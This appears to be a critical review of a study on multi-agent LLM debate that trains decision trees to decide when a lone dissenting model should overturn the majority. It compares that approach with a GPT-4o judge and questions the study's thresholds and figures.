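A rule that identified when a lone dissenter is right would be more accurate than any fixed way of counting votes. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a rule in debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models answered 1,754 questions from six sets and debated each one for two rounds. They remained split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and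 siding with the minority whenever it was right would have raised that to 84.3%.

Always following the minority would be far worse than following the majority, so the researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees to estimate the probability that the minority is right from 22 features of each debate. Ten features described how the agents had argued, for example whether the dissenter had kept its position and how often other agents had supported each side's reasoning. Four described how the answers had changed, and eight were GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. They overturned the majority when the estimated probability exceeded a threshold.

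The table compares it with other methods. A correct reversal replaces a wrong majority answer with the right one. The net gain is the number of correct reversals minus the number of wrong reversals, as a share of all 1,754 questions.

| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
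| Best single feature | 7 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

As a judge, GPT-4o rescued more correct minorities than Minority Sentinel did, but it also wrongly overturned far more majorities. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters, but their comparison does not establish that. The judge was right in 43% of its reversals, compared with 25.5% for random reversals, so it had some ability to identify correct minorities. Minority Sentinel also had labelled examples and a threshold, which the judge lacked. A judge that overturned majorities only when its confidence was very high might have produced a gain.

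The harm from wrong reversals is also uncertain. In the figures, the majority is right on all 511 splits that the minority got wrong, so no split has two wrong answers. Majorities would then have been right about as often when the agents split (74.5%) as when all three agreed (74.2%), which would be surprising. If the majority was also wrong in some of the 511 cases, overturning it there would have lost no correct answers, and the table makes both the judge and the rule of always following the minority look worse than they were.

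Minority Sentinel's gains varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, all 11 reversals were correct and accuracy rose by 8 points, probably because a dissenter can point to a specific error in a calculation. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the program made one reversal. MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths exam questions, accounted for seven of the nine wrong reversals, and dissenters there sometimes defended wrong answers as steadily as others defended correct ones.

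The program needs labelled debates for training, and most of its 22 features come from records that a plain vote does not keep. The GPT-4o ratings require another model call for each split, but without them the net gain was still 1.43 points. He and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each of the six sets, using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. One set contained only 33 splits, so some of the thresholds may fit chance patterns. With a single threshold for all sets, also chosen after the fact, the gain fell to 1.08 points.
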